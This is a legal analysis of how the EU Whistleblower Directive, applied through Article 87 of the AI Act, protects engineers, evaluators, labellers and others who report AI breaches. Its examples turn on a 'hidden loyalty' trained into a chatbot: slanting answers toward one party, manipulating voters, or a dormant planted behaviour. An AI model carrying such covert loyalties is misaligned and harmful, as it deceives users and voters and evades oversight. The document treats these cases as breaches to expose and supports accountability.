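The Whistleblower Directive protects only some of the people who report a covered breach, depending on how they learned of it, where they work and when they reported it. Protection may also depend on whether their country has updated its law, because Article 87 of the AI Act applies the Directive to AI breaches without specifying what a worker can demand from a private employer.

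### Who can report

The Directive covers workers, self-employed people, shareholders, board members, volunteers, trainees and anyone working under the supervision of a contractor, subcontractor or supplier. It also covers people who report after leaving a job, and applicants who learned of a breach during recruitment. All of them must have learned of the breach in a "work-related context", which means they got the information through their work and could suffer retaliation in connection with that work.

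An ordinary user who notices that a chatbot always praises one party therefore has no protection. It is less clear whether the Directive protects a university researcher who finds the same slant by questioning a public chatbot. The researcher learned of it through work, but the breach must also be at an organisation that the person reporting it works for or has contact with through work. A researcher who relies on the developer for data or funding would meet that condition more easily than one who has only used its website.

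The person most likely to know about a hidden loyalty is an engineer in post-training, the stage at which a developer shapes a model's behaviour after its initial training. The engineer clearly qualifies for protection, and still does after leaving, when the company could retaliate with a bad reference or a lawsuit over trade secrets. But the Directive does not excuse the engineer's own part in the breach. An engineer who trained the loyalty into the model on the owner's orders and later reported it could still be liable for the training, even though the company could not lawfully punish the report.

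An outside evaluator who tests the model is usually self-employed or works for a testing firm. The developer cannot dismiss the evaluator, but it can stop hiring the firm. The Directive addresses this by protecting companies that the reporter owns or works for, and by listing early termination of a service contract as retaliation. However, only a natural person can be a reporter, so an evaluator is safer submitting the report personally than leaving it to the firm.

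A data-labelling contractor, who rates or writes sample answers for training, might notice instructions to mark down every answer that criticises a particular company. The contractor would know little about their purpose, but the Directive also covers reasonable suspicions. It applies however many subcontractors there are between the labeller and the developer.

An employee of a company that builds on the model might discover the slant while testing a product and report it. Their own company might then retaliate for fear of losing its supplier. The Directive's definition of retaliation covers this because it includes any unjustified harm at work that a report prompts, whoever committed the breach.

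### Insiders in the United States

Many of these people work in the United States under American contracts, and the Directive's articles contain no rule on where it applies. Koivula and Koch think it applies only if EU law governs the professional relationship. On this view, it covers someone who works in the EU under a non-EU contract and someone who works elsewhere under an EU employment contract, whatever their citizenship. National law normally governs employment contracts, so the practical question is whether a Member State's employment law applies.

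The Directive usually protects people who work in the EU even if their contracts choose another country's law. Under the Rome I Regulation, which determines the law governing a contract, a clause choosing Californian law cannot deprive employees of the mandatory protection of the country where they habitually work. Article 24 of the Directive also requires Member States to ensure that no employment condition, including an arbitration agreement, can waive a whistleblower's rights. An engineer in Dublin with a standard American contract should therefore have the same protection as a colleague whose contract is governed by Irish law.

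An engineer in San Francisco with the same contract probably has no protection under EU law. *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025), from the AI Whistleblower Initiative that Koch founded, explains that a California-based employee can report to the AI Office but will not receive EU protection from retaliation. The AI Act applies to providers worldwide, and the Directive's list of protected people doesn't mention where they work. But the Directive relies on Member States to prohibit retaliation, and a European country's law has little force against an American company that dismisses an American employee in California.

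American law may fill part of this gap. According to AIWI, an insider might qualify for protection under the US Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) whistleblower programme if the information shows that the company materially misled its shareholders. An insider who reports to the AI Office does not automatically lose that protection, but must follow a separate procedure for the SEC. In the election case, an engineer could use this route if the platform had assured investors that its chatbot was neutral. The route suits the software case less well, unless the developer had told shareholders that its code was secure. AIWI also expected California's attorney general to open a reporting channel under the state law SB 53.

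### Whether Article 87 binds private employers

The Court of Justice held in *Marshall* (1986) and *Faccini Dori* (1994) that a directive cannot by itself impose obligations on a private person. A worker whose country has not implemented a directive therefore cannot normally rely on it against a private employer. A regulation can impose such obligations, and in *Muñoz* (2002) the Court let a grape grower enforce an EU regulation on fruit standards against a competitor. Article 87 is part of a regulation but applies a directive, so it fits neither case exactly.

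One argument for letting workers rely on Article 87 before national legislators act is that it is part of a regulation. Oireachtas Library & Research Service's *Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Bill 2026* (2026), a briefing for the Irish parliament, explains that a regulation applies directly under Article 288 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the EU. If Article 87 had no effect until national legislators acted, it would work like a directive. Some of the Directive's rules are also precise enough for a court to apply. For example, people who report properly "shall not incur liability of any kind" for disclosing the information, and once they show that they reported and then suffered harm, the employer must prove that it had good reasons for its actions.

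On the opposite reading, Article 87 applies the Directive as it stands, and the Directive's obligations fall on Member States. Article 19 requires states to take "the necessary measures to prohibit" retaliation, rather than itself forbidding employers to retaliate. Even the precise rules on liability and proof in Article 21 appear among the measures that states must take. In *Monte Arcosu* (2001), the Court held that individuals could not derive rights from provisions of a regulation that left states a discretion they had not yet exercised. Pinsent Masons' *Irish law for enforcing the EU AI Act set to be finalised* makes the general point that some parts of the AI Act need supplementary national legislation.

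The worker's argument is stronger if it relies on Article 87 only to add the AI Act to the breaches that national whistleblower laws cover. That addition leaves states no discretion. Every Member State had adopted a whistleblower law by July 2025, according to Koivula and Koch, so courts already have national bans on retaliation to apply. A court could then use the existing ban to protect an engineer who reported a hidden loyalty. The employer would object that this indirectly enforces a directive against a private party, and that it could not have found the obligation in national law. That objection should succeed against a criminal penalty for retaliation, but it is less convincing against reinstatement or compensation.

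By early December 2026 no court was known to have ruled on this. If the worker's argument failed, the court would still have to interpret national law in line with the Directive as far as the national wording allowed, as the Court of Justice required in *Marleasing* (1990). A worker who still lost could try to claim damages from the state under *Francovich* (1991) for not updating its law. An employee of a public authority has a simpler case, because *Marshall* lets individuals rely on a directive's precise rules against the state as an employer.

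### Germany, Ireland and France

Germany has removed the doubt by adding breaches of the AI Act to the list of breaches its whistleblower law covers. The amending act appeared in the federal law gazette on 28 July 2026 (Bundesgesetzblatt, 2026) and took effect the next day, four days before Article 87 applied. An engineer in Berlin can therefore rely on German law against a private employer. The amendment did not add breaches of the DSA.

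Ireland and France did not need that amendment, because their whistleblower laws already go further than the Directive's list. Ireland's weakness is in how workers report. In *AI Office of Ireland established under the AI Regulation Bill 2026* (2026), the Department of Enterprise, Tourism and Employment announced a new national authority to coordinate enforcement of the AI Act and promised further legislation in the autumn. Irish law also designates "prescribed persons", officials who can receive disclosures about their own field. The *Protected Disclosures Act 2014 (Disclosure to Prescribed Persons) (Amendment) Order 2026* (Irish Statute Book, 2026) added officials for retirement savings, gambling and the maritime area that June, but none for AI. Workers can still report to the Protected Disclosures Commissioner, who accepts reports from any sector.

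The unresolved question about Article 87 matters most in countries that copied the Directive's list into national law and have not added the AI Act. Koivula and Koch expected some delay in adding it. They note that in 2024 the Commission found shortcomings in several national laws, including in their protection against retaliation.

### Reports made before August 2026

The Commission dated the Directive's protection for reports of AI Act breaches from 2 August 2026. AIWI argued that the protection already applied because the AI Act is a product safety law, but this argument is weak because the Directive covers only the product safety laws listed in its annex. Kinstellar's *New pressure, new delays* (2025) points out that reports made before that date could still qualify if the same facts breached a listed law. This helps in the investor case, but in the election case, an engineer who reported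 only the manipulation of voters probably had no protection.

The protection can cover reports of breaches that happened before it took effect. For example, a former employee might report in December 2026 that a chatbot manipulated voters in autumn 2025. That report would concern an infringement of the AI Act, because the Act's ban on manipulation already applied in autumn 2025.

The outcome is less clear if an engineer reported in May 2026 and the company dismissed them in October. The company would argue that the engineer had no reasonable grounds in May to think the Directive covered the report, because the Commission was publicly stating that it did not. The engineer would reply that the law prohibits the dismissal itself, which happened after Article 87 applied. The Court of Justice generally applies new rules to the future effects of existing situations, which supports the engineer.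 But the company may have a stronger argument from the text, because the Directive makes protection depend on conditions at the time of reporting.

An engineer still employed in August could have avoided the problem by reporting again. The Directive lets national authorities close repetitive reports that contain nothing new, but it does not withdraw protection from the people who file them. If the company dismissed the engineer after the second report, it would have to prove that it had good reasons. Article 87 would be of little help if the company had already dismissed the engineer in June.

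### The Commission's two reporting tools

An insider can report within the company, to a national authority or to an EU body, and does not have to go to the company first. In the dormant case, an internal report makes sense, because an honest company would want to know what its employee had planted. In the election case, the owner who gave the order might control the people who handle the report.

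According to Pingen, the AI Office launched a reporting tool for the AI Act in November 2025. Like the Commission's older DSA tool, it accepts anonymous reports in any official EU language.

| | AI Act tool | DSA tool |
|---|---|---|
| Who may use it | People professionally connected to providers of general-purpose models, or to providers or deployers of systems that the AI Office supervises | People with inside information about very large platforms or search engines |
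| What they may report | Breaches of the AI Act and other harmful practices | Breaches of the DSA, including those concerning recommender systems, advertising and elections |
| Acknowledgement | Within seven working days | No stated deadline |
| Decision on whether the case is within its remit | Within 14 working days | No stated deadline |
| Feedback on what the Commission has done | Within three months, or six in exceptional cases | No stated deadline |
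| Protection from retaliation | Under the Directive since 2 August 2026, for people it covers | Only if the Directive or national law covers the breach for another reason |

The European Commission's AI Act tool also has a secure inbox where users can answer follow-up questions without revealing their names. This is useful in a hidden-loyalty case because investigators may need to ask which version of the model to test or where the training records are.

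The tool does not cover every AI product. *Whistleblower tool and Complaints tool for AI Act*, a summary by Latvia's central bank, Latvijas Banka, lists prohibited practices and model providers' duties among the subjects people can report. But a report about the investor's assistant would fall outside the AI Office's remit if the assistant runs on a licensed model. AIWI expects the Office to refer such reports to national channels.

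An employee of a company that builds on the model seems to qualify as "professionally connected" to the model's provider, although AIWI's examples are employees, contractors and suppliers, and don't include customers. The employer itself can use only the complaints channel for downstream providers.

### Confidentiality without protection from retaliation

For a reporter in California, confidentiality may be the only safeguard that the EU offers. According to AIWI, three dedicated staff members at the AI Office receive all the reports, and the Office needs the reporter's consent to share identifying information with third parties. AIWI considers these rules stricter than those of the DSA tool and describes them as the Office's voluntary commitment to the standard that the Directive sets for national authorities. AIWI advised on the policies for the AI Office's tool, but it acknowledges that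 it cannot verify how they work in practice.

These promises do not stop an employer from working out who made the report. Even under the Directive's own standard, authorities may reveal a reporter's identity where the law requires it for an investigation or court case, for example to protect the accused company's rights of defence. They must normally warn the reporter first.

Protection from retaliation applies once confidentiality has failed. A covered engineer who is dismissed can ask a court for interim relief and compensation, and the employer must justify the dismissal. Someone who reported anonymously keeps these rights after being identified, but must first prove that they made the report. They therefore need to keep evidence of it, such as access to the tool's inbox.

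The AI Office may take three months to give feedback, which is too late if a hidden loyalty is influencing an election three weeks away. Article 15 of the Directive allows people to go public without reporting first if they reasonably believe that the breach may pose an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. They may also do so if an authority is unlikely to address the breach effectively, for instance because somebody may destroy the evidence. An order to swing an imminent vote fits the first condition well. A loyalty written into a system prompt fits the second, because the owner can delete the prompt in seconds. Koivula and Koch warn that Member States have implemented this option differently and often treat it as a last resort, so an engineer who goes to the press may be safer in one country than in another.
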